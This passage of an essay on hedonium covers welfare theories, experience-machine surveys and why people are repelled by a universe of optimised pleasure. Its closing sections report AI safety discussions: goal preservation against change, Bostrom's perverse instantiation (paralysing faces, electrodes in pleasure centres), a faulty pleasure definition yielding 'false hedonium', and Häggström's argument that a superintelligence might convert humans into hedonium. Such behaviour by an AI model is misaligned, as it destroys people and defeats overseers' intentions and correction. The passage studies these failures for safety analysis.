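| Mind that knows one digit | 1,000,000 | 1, 0, 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One of a pair of puzzle-solvers | 10,000 | 2, 2, 2 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
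| Small rich life | 500 | 6, 6, 6 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Full human life | 20 | 60, 60, 60 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 3,600 |

Requiring a combination leads her to build the puzzle-solvers instead of the digit, and a threshold leads her to build the small rich life. Most people would count both changes as improvements, but in every column she still builds many copies of one design. If a full human life took 10,000 units of energy instead of 50,000, it would come first in the last column, and she would build a hundred identical human lives. A threshold also creates the kind of sharp jump that Pummer objects to, since a life that scores 4.9 on each good is worth nothing and one that scores 5 on each is worth 15.

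Perfectionism holds that a creature does well by fulfilling its nature, so a good life for a human differs from a good life for a dog. Dietz notes that perfectionists can therefore say that what is good for someone suits her as she already is. The engineer, however, chooses her creatures' natures. If she designs a being whose nature is to keep a register at 1, perfectionism implies that it will flourish perfectly by doing so.

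A perfectionist can reply that some natures are higher than others and that fulfilling a higher one is worth more. As with higher pleasures, enough register-keepers will outweigh any finite difference in worth. If the difference is infinite, the engineer will look for the surroundings that use the fewest resources while still letting a being of the highest kind flourish. That could produce a galaxy full of identical, excellent human lives.

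### Why the copies keep coming back

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, shows that this result doesn't depend on the theory of welfare. It needs only two principles, Pareto and Anonymity. Under Pareto, if two worlds contain the same subjects, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of subjects at each level of welfare.

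Suppose three very different people have welfare of 8, 9 and 10. Pareto implies that it would be better if all three were at 10. Anonymity implies that this improved world is exactly as good as one with three copies of the best-off person. So the world with three copies is better than the original one. The argument is the same whether the numbers stand for pleasure, satisfied desires or achievements.

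The argument also doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Three copies at 10 have higher average welfare than the three different people, and their welfare is equal. So the average view still favors copies, even though it gives no reason to fill a galaxy with them.

People object that a galaxy of optimized matter uses up everything and is all the same. These two features come from different premises.

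| Premise given up | Reason to convert more and more matter | Reason to make everything the same |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare adds value without limit | Fades as the total grows | Remains |
| Creating new subjects with good lives is good | Disappears for new subjects | Disappears for new subjects |
| The value of a world depends only on the welfare of its parts | Depends on what replaces it | Can disappear |

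On a bounded view, each additional galaxy of optimized lives eventually adds almost no value, so the engineer would have less reason to expand. But if value still depends only on total welfare, copies of her best design will reach any given total with the fewest resources, so she would have no reason to build anything different.

A more sweeping response is to deny that adding new subjects is good. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer describes a button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else worse off. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, so she has no complaint. Someone who thinks that only such complaints matter has no reason to create Eve, hedonium, register agents or puzzle-solvers, whatever welfare is. But on this view, a future full of flourishing people isn't worth creating for their sake either.

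An objection that applies only to creating new lives does not stop an engineer from optimizing the people who already exist. She could give Kate a trillion registers and a strong, satisfied desire about each, or a billion years of the same pleasure. Ruling out the first would require denying that new satisfied desires benefit Kate, and ruling out the second would require denying that the same pleasure keeps adding to her welfare.

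### Valuing the world as a whole

Someone who wants good new lives to count, but objects to making them all the same, must reject the assumption that the welfare of each life determines the value of the whole population. Objective-list theorists have a natural way to do this. Forethought observes that reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. If so, the value of solving a puzzle depends on who else has solved it, and a trillion pairs of minds that solve the same puzzle don't have a trillion equal achievements.

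The Saturation View extends this idea to welfare in general. It arranges possible kinds of experience in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, but each spot has a maximum brightness. The value of a world with no suffering is the total brightness of its landscape.

In a simplified version with nine kinds of experience and no spillover between neighboring kinds, a kind with *x* units of welfare could contribute *x*/(*x* + 1) to the world's value. If an engineer puts 72 units into one kind, the world is worth 72/73, or about 0.99. If she puts 8 units into each of the nine, it is worth 9 × 8/9, or 8. Even if producing this variety halved the total welfare, she would have 4 units of each kind and a value of 9 × 4/5, or 7.2, which is more than any quantity of a single kind could contribute.

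But in this model the light levels off almost at once, and MacAskill prefers a version in which it doesn't. He wants the theory to behave like the total view in ordinary situations, so he suggests that it might take about 10³⁶ replicas to get halfway to the limit for one kind. Bostrom estimates that a single star could run about 10²⁵ minds, so an engineer with one star would be far below the limit and would still do best by making almost nothing but copies. She would have a strong reason to vary her design only if she had something like a supercluster, which Bostrom estimates could run 10³⁸ minds.

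Even then the engineer might not create whole lives. MacAskill leans toward counting experiences or similar events separately, partly because a version that counted whole lives would favor helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. If experiences count separately, the engineer should find the example of each kind of good experience that uses the fewest resources, and make enough of each. The result could be an immense number of one-second minds, each enjoying something different. Anyone who wants the universe to contain decades-long friendships would have to give them a place in the landscape that no collection of moments could fill.

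The view is harder to defend when applied to suffering, which MacAskill considers the strongest argument against it. If the badness of suffering levels off too, then once a civilization has made enough of one kind of dolorium, another galaxy of the same kind makes the world hardly any worse. Creating that galaxy along with one new, barely pleasant experience could even count as an improvement. If the badness of suffering instead grows without limit while the value of happiness levels off, enough suffering outweighs the best possible future, and even a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome takes priority over everything good a civilization could make.

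## Deciding how much weight the revulsion deserves

Many people look for an alternative to hedonism because a universe of hedonium horrifies them. The alternatives also have problems, such as the sudden break that lexical superiority requires in a series of small steps, or the Saturation View's trouble with suffering. These problems are worth accepting if the horror is good evidence that hedonium would be a bad use of the universe, but not if the horror comes from a mistake.

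The Wayward Axolotl's *Hedonic Utilitarianism*, an essay on a philosophy blog, describes turning the Earth into a factory for blissful mouse brains in jars, with a few humans left alive to run it. The blogger expects most people to find this horrific, and is probably right. But the factory has several features that people might dislike. It replaces all other life, the brains all have much the same experience and never do anything, and brains in jars are unpleasant to picture. Someone can be horrified by the factory without knowing which of these features she objects to.

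### What people recoil from

She can find out by changing one feature at a time.

| What she may be recoiling from | How to change the case | What it means if the revulsion goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the present world | Make the hedonium in a lifeless galaxy that nobody else could ever use | She objects to what hedonium would replace |
| Monotony | Give every mind a different pleasure | She values variety, which an engineer could supply for some extra energy |
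| Absence of agency | Let each mind make choices that change its simulated world | She wants subjects that act as well as feel |
| Doubt that the matter feels anything | Use contented animals instead of devices | She may still think pleasure is all that matters |
| Disgust at artificial pleasure | Suppose the same blissful minds evolved without an engineer | She objects to where the pleasure comes from |

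The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart considered something like the animal version in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined using contraception to shrink the human population until just enough people remained to look after many millions of contented sheep. Hardly anyone doubts that sheep can feel content, and nobody dies to make room for them. Smart still found it hard to agree that this would be ideal, so doubt about consciousness can't fully explain his reluctance.

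Changing one feature of the case at a time can mislead, because some features may matter only in combination. For example, repetition might bother people only when the subject cannot stop it. If five features can each be present or absent, there are 32 versions of the case, and a thorough survey would show each version to a different group.

In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) surveyed people about a future close to hedonium, in which everyone is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure without any simulated world. Only 5.3 percent of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. Inglis counts the result against hedonism, and it suggests that the revulsion is widespread. But the machine removes variety and agency and ends human society at the same time, so the figure doesn't show which loss people minded.

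### The experience machine

Robert Nozick first described his experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine gives you any experience you want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time, and while connected you believe everything is really happening. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the connection last for the rest of your life. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

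Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thought we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, while someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob." He also objected that the machine would confine us to a reality that people had made.

People can be wrong about what is good for them, so their refusal to enter the experience machine doesn't directly refute hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about living in reality because it really is good for them. The argument weakens if something else, such as a bias, explains their choice better.

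The experience machine tests only some of the objections to hedonium. Its users already exist, and although they lose contact with the real world and the ability to affect it, they have varied, eventful lives in which they seem to make choices. Someone could therefore plug in happily and still object to filling a galaxy with identical pulses of pleasure.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students, or 84 percent, chose reality over Nozick's machine. About a third of the 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. With those students excluded, about 77 percent of the rest still chose reality. Misunderstanding the case therefore explains some of the refusals but not most.

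### Asking people who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a 2010 paper, *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they wanted to be unplugged. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

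De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers pointed out that the reversed case invites the same bias in favor of the machine, which is now the status quo. His own scenario is about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and will forget having chosen. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself.

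*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. The table gives the results of these experiments and two later ones from *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018).

| Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 | 84% |
| Already inside, told nothing about reality | 24 | 54% |
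| Already inside, really a prisoner | 24 | 13% |
| Already inside, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | About 80 | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| A new offer for oneself, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | 140 | 58% |
| The same offer, when family and friends have all plugged in | 101 | 32% |

The 13 percent is three students who preferred prison to the machine, so it doesn't measure how little we care about reality, though people sometimes cite it that way. The group told nothing about life outside the machine is more informative. If its members had cared only about keeping the life they knew, nearly all of them should have stayed, but 13 of the 24 wanted to leave. When De Brigard added, for another group, that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, 59 percent chose to stay. His experiment therefore supports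 a large effect of familiarity, but it doesn't show that reality counts for nothing.

Weijers also measured how much each change contributed to the shift between Nozick's case and the first version of Boris's. Removing irrelevant details from the story raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and specifying that the stranger already divided his time between the machine and reality added another 12. Weijers concludes that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters to well-being.

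In an earlier version, where the machine's users really made autonomous decisions, about 60 percent of 124 people chose the machine. In the later one, where users only felt as if they made such decisions, 55 percent did. The gap is small enough to be chance, so these students don't seem to have cared much whether Boris's agency was real. They might have cared more if he hadn't even felt like an agent, as in the simplest kinds of hedonium.

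Rowland's result shows that most people value reality, since 73 of 81 chose it when nothing else was at stake. The survey offered no "makes no difference" option, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The result doesn't show how much they value reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on hedonism notes that when two lives are equally pleasant, any extra good in one of them looks like a bonus. Even someone who was 99 percent sure of hedonism would have a reason to choose the life that has it. Someone who values reality this way might still give it up for enough pleasure, and the first version of Boris's case suggests that many people would.

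The last two rows are harder to explain as bias. The machine's users would meet only simulated versions of their families and friends, but most people wanted to plug in once the real ones had done so and were out of reach. Apparently, much of what they valued about reality was the particular people in it. An empty galaxy contains nobody they know, so this attachment gives them no reason to object to converting it into hedonium.

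Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about a hypothetical pill that would increase their pleasure without changing how they perceive the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 53 percent favored the pill, compared with 29 percent for the experience machine. Artificial pleasure alone seems to repel fewer people than a false world does, though nearly half refused the pill.

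### The contented electrode operator

Smart's best-known case removes more of the usual objections. He imagines a man who does a full day's work, then goes home and spends a few hours stimulating his brain through electrodes like those that Olds and Milner put in rats. This is the man's greatest pleasure, and it has no bad aftereffects. Smart adds that medicine, engineering and agriculture might one day be so advanced that most people could spend most of their time this way without anyone going hungry. He says a pure hedonist would have to call this a satisfactory society.

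Nobody in the story dies or neglects a duty, and the man certainly feels something. Smart still recoils: "Men were made for higher things, one can't help wanting to say." He adds that he knows men weren't made for anything, since natural selection produced them.

Smart explains part of the reaction by distinguishing between being content in a state and being content now at the prospect of it. He would be annoyed to learn that he would become an electrode operator tomorrow, even if he knew that he would be perfectly contented from then on. Conversely, he once bought a ticket for a cable car knowing that halfway up the mountain he would wish he hadn't, yet he would have been annoyed if the seller had refused him. According to Smart, calling someone happy partly expresses approval of the prospect of being like that, which is why people hesitate to call the operator happy even though he is enjoying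 himself.

People who feel revulsion at hedonium are judging a state they haven't experienced. A hedonist can say that their revulsion is evidence of what they want now, but not of how good the pleasure would be. But approval from a mind built to adore its own state has no more authority, because that mind would approve however little the state was worth.

Smart thinks two utilitarians who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the electrodes because of an ultimate difference in attitude, and he doesn't call the refusal a mistake. If he is right, revulsion may not be the kind of reaction that can be mistaken.

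### Numbers and pleasures too large to picture

People are bad at responding to large numbers. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of oil. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Someone who compares a few billion human lives with 10³⁸ blissful minds probably isn't responding to the difference in number either.

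Scope insensitivity could explain why people fail to see hedonium as enormously good, but not why it horrifies them, since ignoring the number of minds should make a huge quantity of something good seem only mildly good. The bias matters most to someone who already thinks each blissful mind has some value but finds it hard to believe that the total could exceed the value of a human civilization.

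In *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), Michael Huemer makes the most thorough case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Huemer reaches it by steps that seem harmless. With illustrative numbers, they look like this:

| World | People and their welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
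| First | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| Second | 1 million at 101, plus 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
| Third | 100 million at 3 | 300 million |

The second world seems better than the first, because everyone in the first is better off in the second and the new people have lives worth living. The third seems better than the second, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare, and perfect equality. If "better than" is transitive, the third is better than the first.

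Huemer then explains why the result still seems wrong. People tend to imagine living in each world and ask which life they would prefer, which ignores how many people each world contains. They underestimate how much many small benefits add up to, and may picture a life barely worth living as worse than it is. Someone who asks herself whether she would like to be hedonium could make the same mistakes. But the argument starts from lives that have positive welfare, so it can't persuade someone who thinks a one-second pulse of bliss adds no welfare.

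Shulman suggests that people undervalue extreme pleasure because they have little experience of it, which is a point about intensity rather than number. A person who tries to picture hedonium may only imagine her own life with everything removed except a pleasant mood, which seems dull. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist 2020) argues more generally that people who raise intuitive objections to utilitarianism are sometimes responding to a different case from the one they mean to consider. With hedonium, someone may accept that the subjects are in bliss but still react to a mental image of gray paste.

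Rosenqvist thinks the right kind of sensory imagination makes moral intuitions more trustworthy, and suggests it also makes utilitarianism more plausible. For hedonium, this could mean remembering the best moment of one's life and imagining it continuing. That would correct the picture of gray paste, but it also draws attention to how the pleasure feels, which is the only thing a hedonist thinks is good. It might lead someone to overlook the circumstances that made the moment good. And if hedonium turned out to be a vast number of mild pleasures, as Knutsson thinks it could, our inability to imagine ecstasy wouldn't explain the revulsion.

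### Evolutionary explanations

Smart suggests that humans like intelligence and complexity because our ancestors survived by thinking. He also imagines a universe whose only conscious being is a sadist who falsely believes that others are in torment and is delighted by it. Most people find this repugnant, but Smart prefers it to a universe whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and grieves. He attributes the repugnance to conditioning. Sadists in our world nearly always do harm, so he thinks we have learned to dislike the state of mind itself, much as a child who got an electric shock with every taste of cheese would come to dislike cheese.

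In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that we should distrust a moral intuition if evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true. One example is the intuition that we should favor our own children. They think the principle that everyone's good matters equally passes this test, because natural selection would hardly have favored animals that cared as much about distant strangers as about their own young.

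The same reasoning works against the desire for contact with reality. An animal satisfied with merely feeling that it had eaten would starve, and one satisfied with merely feeling that it had allies would have no help in a fight. Natural selection would therefore have made us want real food and real friends even if pleasure were the only good.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also discuss Roger Crisp's comparison of two lives that feel exactly alike. In one, a person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries; in the other, a machine produces the same experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it contributes something to the world, and mistake this for its being better for the person living it. One could test this by supposing that the novel and discoveries are lost before anyone else sees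 them. Anyone who still thinks the real life is better for the novelist isn't just giving her credit for helping others.

Critics reply that these explanations threaten hedonism too, because an animal that thought pleasure worth seeking would have done well whether or not pleasure was good. Rosenqvist points out that a utilitarian who distrusts all moral intuitions loses most or all of the support for utilitarianism, including the intuition that pleasure is good. The utilitarian therefore has to discredit particular intuitions without discrediting the ones that support her own view.

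Hedonists can answer, as Rawlette does, that we know pleasure is good from experiencing it, without relying on an intuition. This supports the claim that pleasure is good, which most people who recoil from hedonium accept, but not the claim that a universe containing only pleasure would be best. The impartial principle that de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend doesn't support that second claim either, because it concerns whose good counts, not what is good.

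### Keeping valuable things that already exist

Explaining the revulsion as status quo bias assumes that it is irrational to prefer something because it already exists. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen denied this. He thought that valuing something includes wanting that particular thing to survive, even when something more valuable could replace it. For example, he wanted his own Oxford college, All Souls, to stay as it was rather than become a somewhat better institution. Critics complain that utilitarians treat people as mere receptacles for value, and Cohen in effect extended this complaint to valuable things.

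Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed a test for status quo bias. Under this test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity needs to explain why the present amount happens to be the best one. On Cohen's view, one possible explanation is that either change might destroy something worth keeping.

We can adapt the test for hedonium. Suppose explorers reach a distant galaxy and find it already consists of blissful minds, which no engineer designed. They could leave it alone or dismantle it to make room for happy people with full lives. If someone wouldn't make such a galaxy but wouldn't dismantle it either, her objection is probably more to change than to hedonium. She could be biased, or she could agree with Cohen and think the blissful minds are now among the things worth preserving. Someone who would dismantle it without regret thinks hedonium is worth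 little or nothing.

Cohen's view gives a good reason not to convert the Earth, and perhaps not to take apart a beautiful lifeless planet. It offers little guidance about ordinary gas and dust, since hardly anyone values a particular cloud of hydrogen. Cohen also described conservatism as a bias in favor of existing value, not an absolute rule, so a large enough gain could still justify a replacement. A hedonist would say the gain from hedonium is large enough.

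### What would show that the reaction is a mistake

Suppose someone starts out thinking that hedonium is as likely as not to be the best use of an empty galaxy. She then pictures it and feels revulsion. If it weren't the best use, she would have had, say, a 95 percent chance of feeling this way. How far she should change her mind depends on how likely she was to feel it even if hedonium were best:

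| Chance of revulsion if hedonium is best | Her new confidence that it is best |
|---|---|
| 90% | 49% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% |

If a person's biases would make her feel revulsion at hedonium whether or not creating it would be bad, the revulsion should hardly affect her view. Careful versions of the thought experiment can remove those biases, so any revulsion that remains is better evidence that creating hedonium would be bad.

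Revulsion at hedonium would look like a mistake if it depended on details that don't matter. To test this, researchers could tell two groups exactly what the same minds feel and do, but describe the minds to one group as a paste covering a planet and to the other as people in a sunlit garden. They could then ask people what they had pictured. If those who remained horrified had mostly pictured unconscious matter, or the death of everyone on Earth, their horror would be no evidence against creating blissful minds in an empty galaxy.

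Deferring to philosophers' reactions doesn't settle the question. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality over the experience machine had imagined the case incorrectly in some way, compared with 39 percent of other people. Philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across versions of the case.

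People who have experienced intense bliss could be better judges of whether the rest of us are failing to imagine it. Researchers could ask meditators who have reached the jhanas whether an endless state of that kind repels them, and whether it repelled them more before they learned to meditate. A decrease would be some evidence for Shulman's explanation, although people who spend years learning to reach such states probably already found them attractive. Researchers would also have to ask about a galaxy that contained nothing else, since a meditator can love the state and still be glad to have a life to return to.

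## Giving an AI the goal of maximizing happiness

Revulsion may stop people from making hedonium on purpose, but they could still make it by accident if they told a powerful enough AI to make everyone happy. Hedonium became a standard example in AI safety because happiness sounds like a harmless goal. Well-meaning people have proposed building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, with the goal of human happiness, while hardly anyone would choose to build one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

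### Training machines on smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2001) worried that a very intelligent machine would look for loopholes in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, as a clever lawyer would. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train a simple machine to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what it had learned into a much more intelligent machine, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were unhappy. Hibbard warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

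In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy this goal too, and that the machine would seem to work until it could replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness involves family, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice but never thinks of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

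Three years later, in a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Hibbard is right that the machine could tell molecular smileys from human smiles, but it would also have to decide whether both count as smiles. Its trainers might show it three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. Yudkowsky points out in *Magical Categories* that these examples fit a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles just as well as one that doesn't. The right rule depends on what the trainers want, and the pictures don't contain that information. More pictures would help only a little. A black-and-white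 image 256 pixels on a side can take 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, and the number of ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number.

Yudkowsky (2006) argued in an email to Hibbard that the trainers wouldn't get the chance to teach the machine that molecular smileys don't count. While the machine is weak, it can't make them, so nobody corrects it. Once it can, the trainers' frowns are a trivial punishment compared with the reward from so many smileys. Even a perfect definition of a human smile wouldn't be enough, because the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

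By 2004, Hibbard had changed the design so that the machine would keep learning what happiness is, guided by whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky thought it might then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The change does allow for the machine's idea of happiness to improve as the machine does. Hibbard was confident that any real intelligence would improve this idea in the direction people want, but someone would still have to show that.

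### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation," in which the AI finds a way to satisfy its final goal "that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal" (quoted in Wolf-Brenner, *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*).

A summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes an example from Bostrom in which the outcome gets worse each time the programmers try to fix it. An AI with the goal of making us smile paralyzes our facial muscles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making us happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains and leaves them on. Bates (2016), reviewing *Superintelligence*, adds that the AI might upload our minds to computers and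 give them the digital equivalent of a drug.

Wolf-Brenner objects that the word "intentions" is too vague. People use AI partly because it finds solutions they haven't thought of. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, it chose a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. Its designers intended it to win but presumably didn't intend that move, and nobody would call the move perverse. Wolf-Brenner also thinks programmers are at fault if they state a goal vaguely. He compares them to a vegetarian who asks for a sandwich without mentioning her diet and gets ham and cheese.

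This criticism matters for hedonium because the AI's makers might have intended to create hedonium. If a utilitarian tells an AI to produce as much pleasure as possible and it fills a galaxy with blissful minds, she may have got what she wanted. Other people could still think the result is terrible, but they would be objecting to her values rather than to a misunderstanding between her and the AI.

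### Real and false hedonium

The utilitarian would still have to define pleasure for the machine. Bostrom points out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a definition must ultimately be written in terms such as mathematical operations and the contents of memory registers. Defining happiness as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" only adds more terms to define.

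In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) show how the outcome depends on the definition of pleasure. Some neuroscientists describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. An AI that maximized this gloss in humans might rewire us to get as much of it as possible from lying still on the ground. If the programmers instead defined pleasure as any reward signal, the AI might fill space with tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it could.

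The people on the ground would probably feel real pleasure. The tiny minds might feel nothing. Armstrong's semantic problem suggests that a high number in a register need not produce any feeling, whatever its label. Matter that meets a faulty definition of pleasure but feels nothing is false hedonium. It could look just like hedonium from outside, and the AI would report success in both cases.

| What fills the galaxy | If only pleasure is good | If pleasure is one good among many | If only suffering matters |
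|---|---|---|---|
| People with rich, happy lives | Good, but far below the best | Best | Bad if anyone suffers |
| Real hedonium | Best | Some value, but most is lost | Neutral |
| False hedonium | Worthless | Worthless | Neutral |

Everyone who thinks a galaxy could contain something good should therefore regard false hedonium as a loss. Hedonists have especially strong reason to worry about it, because the future they hope for is the easiest to confuse with it. They also can't rely on the machine's measurements. Researchers optimized euphorics to win forced choices, and these raised language models' happiness ratings, but the higher ratings didn't show that the models felt anything.

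### How a small error takes over

Suppose a definition of pleasure is right about all but one of a million kinds of system. The exception is a bare counter, which the definition rates as happy as a blissful mind. Someone who used this definition to survey one system of each kind would make a single mistake. But an AI might use it to decide what to build with a million units of energy. If a blissful mind takes 1,000 units and a counter takes 1, the AI can make either 1,000 minds or a million counters. The counters would score a thousand times higher in total, so the AI would build only counters and produce no pleasure.

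An error in the AI's definition of pleasure would do much more damage than random faults in the devices it builds. If one device in a hundred came out broken, the other 99 would still feel pleasure. A wrong definition could affect every device, because the AI looks for the design that scores highest for the energy used, and a design that scores well without the machinery for real pleasure will often use less energy. Bostrom's pleasure-maximizing AI has this weakness because it leaves out any mental faculty that its definition of pleasure doesn't require.

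In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom estimates what is at stake by counting the human lives a civilization could simulate. He supposes that it could perform 10⁸⁵ computer operations in all and that simulating a 100-year life would take about 10²⁷, which allows for at least 10⁵⁸ lives. If each life's happiness were a single teardrop of joy, the teardrops could fill Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He adds that we should make sure they "truly are tears of joy."

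When new evidence suggested that Olds and Milner's rats might have felt craving rather than pleasure, neuroscientists could change their interpretation of the lever-pressing. An AI with the goal of maximizing lever-pressing would have no reason to change its goal, even if it understood the evidence.

### Häggström's argument

A superintelligence might not need our definition if it could work out for itself what is good. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could also reason about ethics, so we shouldn't assume it would keep a destructive goal. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that ethical reasoning could itself lead the machine to kill us. The argument has four premises:

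1. Hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover this.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that discovers it will act on it.
4. The matter in human brains would yield more pleasure as hedonium.

If all four claims are true, a superintelligence with enough power would turn everything within its reach, including us, into hedonium. This would happen even if its builders had given it a different goal, such as making paperclips. The hedonium would presumably be real, because an AI that had discovered the whole truth about morality would know what pleasure is.

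The first premise requires moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. In a 2009 survey that Bostrom cites, 56.4 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 27.7 percent toward anti-realism. Only 23.6 percent favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so the first premise is much less popular than realism alone.

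Häggström is skeptical of moral realism. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who is as sure as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong but thinks that putting "it is true that" in front of the claim adds nothing. If what counts as bad depends on an agent's goals, the claim that killing everyone is bad would be false from a Go-playing AI's point of view. Greater intelligence won't lead the AI to accept the claim, because intelligent agents are good at avoiding false beliefs.

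Even if there are moral truths that a machine can discover, it might not care about them. Häggström imagines the Go-playing AI learning that killing all humans would reduce the world's pleasure and reacting with "Yes, but so what." This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A paperclip maximizer that considered switching to a better goal would have to judge the switch by its present goal. It would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and nearly always keep the goal it had. (Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips to change its goal and threatens to destroy it if it refuses.)

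A defender of the third premise can answer that an agent who really understands that it ought to do something will therefore be motivated to do it. People often seem to be counterexamples. Someone can agree that she ought to give away most of her money and then keep it. The defender might say that she doesn't fully believe it, or that she is being irrational in a way a superintelligence wouldn't be. Häggström admits that his paperclip argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which defenders of the third premise deny. He still doubts that every intelligent agent would be compelled to act morally, and the defender has given no independent reason to think so.

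In an earlier blog post, *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström (2014) describes the bleaker possibility that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that evolution has deluded us into thinking we are mostly happy. A world without sentient beings would then have the highest possible total welfare, zero, and a utilitarian superintelligence would try to exterminate all sentient beings. But a delusion produced by evolution would tell us little about minds designed for pleasure. The argument would rule out hedonium only if suffering had to outweigh enjoyment in every possible mind.

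If only the first premise is true, a superintelligence won't adopt hedonistic utilitarianism on its own, and its designers may be able to give it whatever values they choose. Häggström says they would then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom's suggestion of reserving one galaxy for us is meant to achieve most of both. Strictly speaking, the first premise already determines what the designers ought to do, so they would be deciding whether to do the right thing even though it would kill everyone they know. If they chose hedonium, they would also have to define pleasure correctly themselves, and if they made a mistake, everyone could die for false hedonium.

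### Futures without joy

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence is more likely not to care about pleasure at all, and they explain why in *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They fear that in ten thousand years, machines will be harvesting the energy of every star within ten thousand light years, "and nobody and nothing is happy about this."

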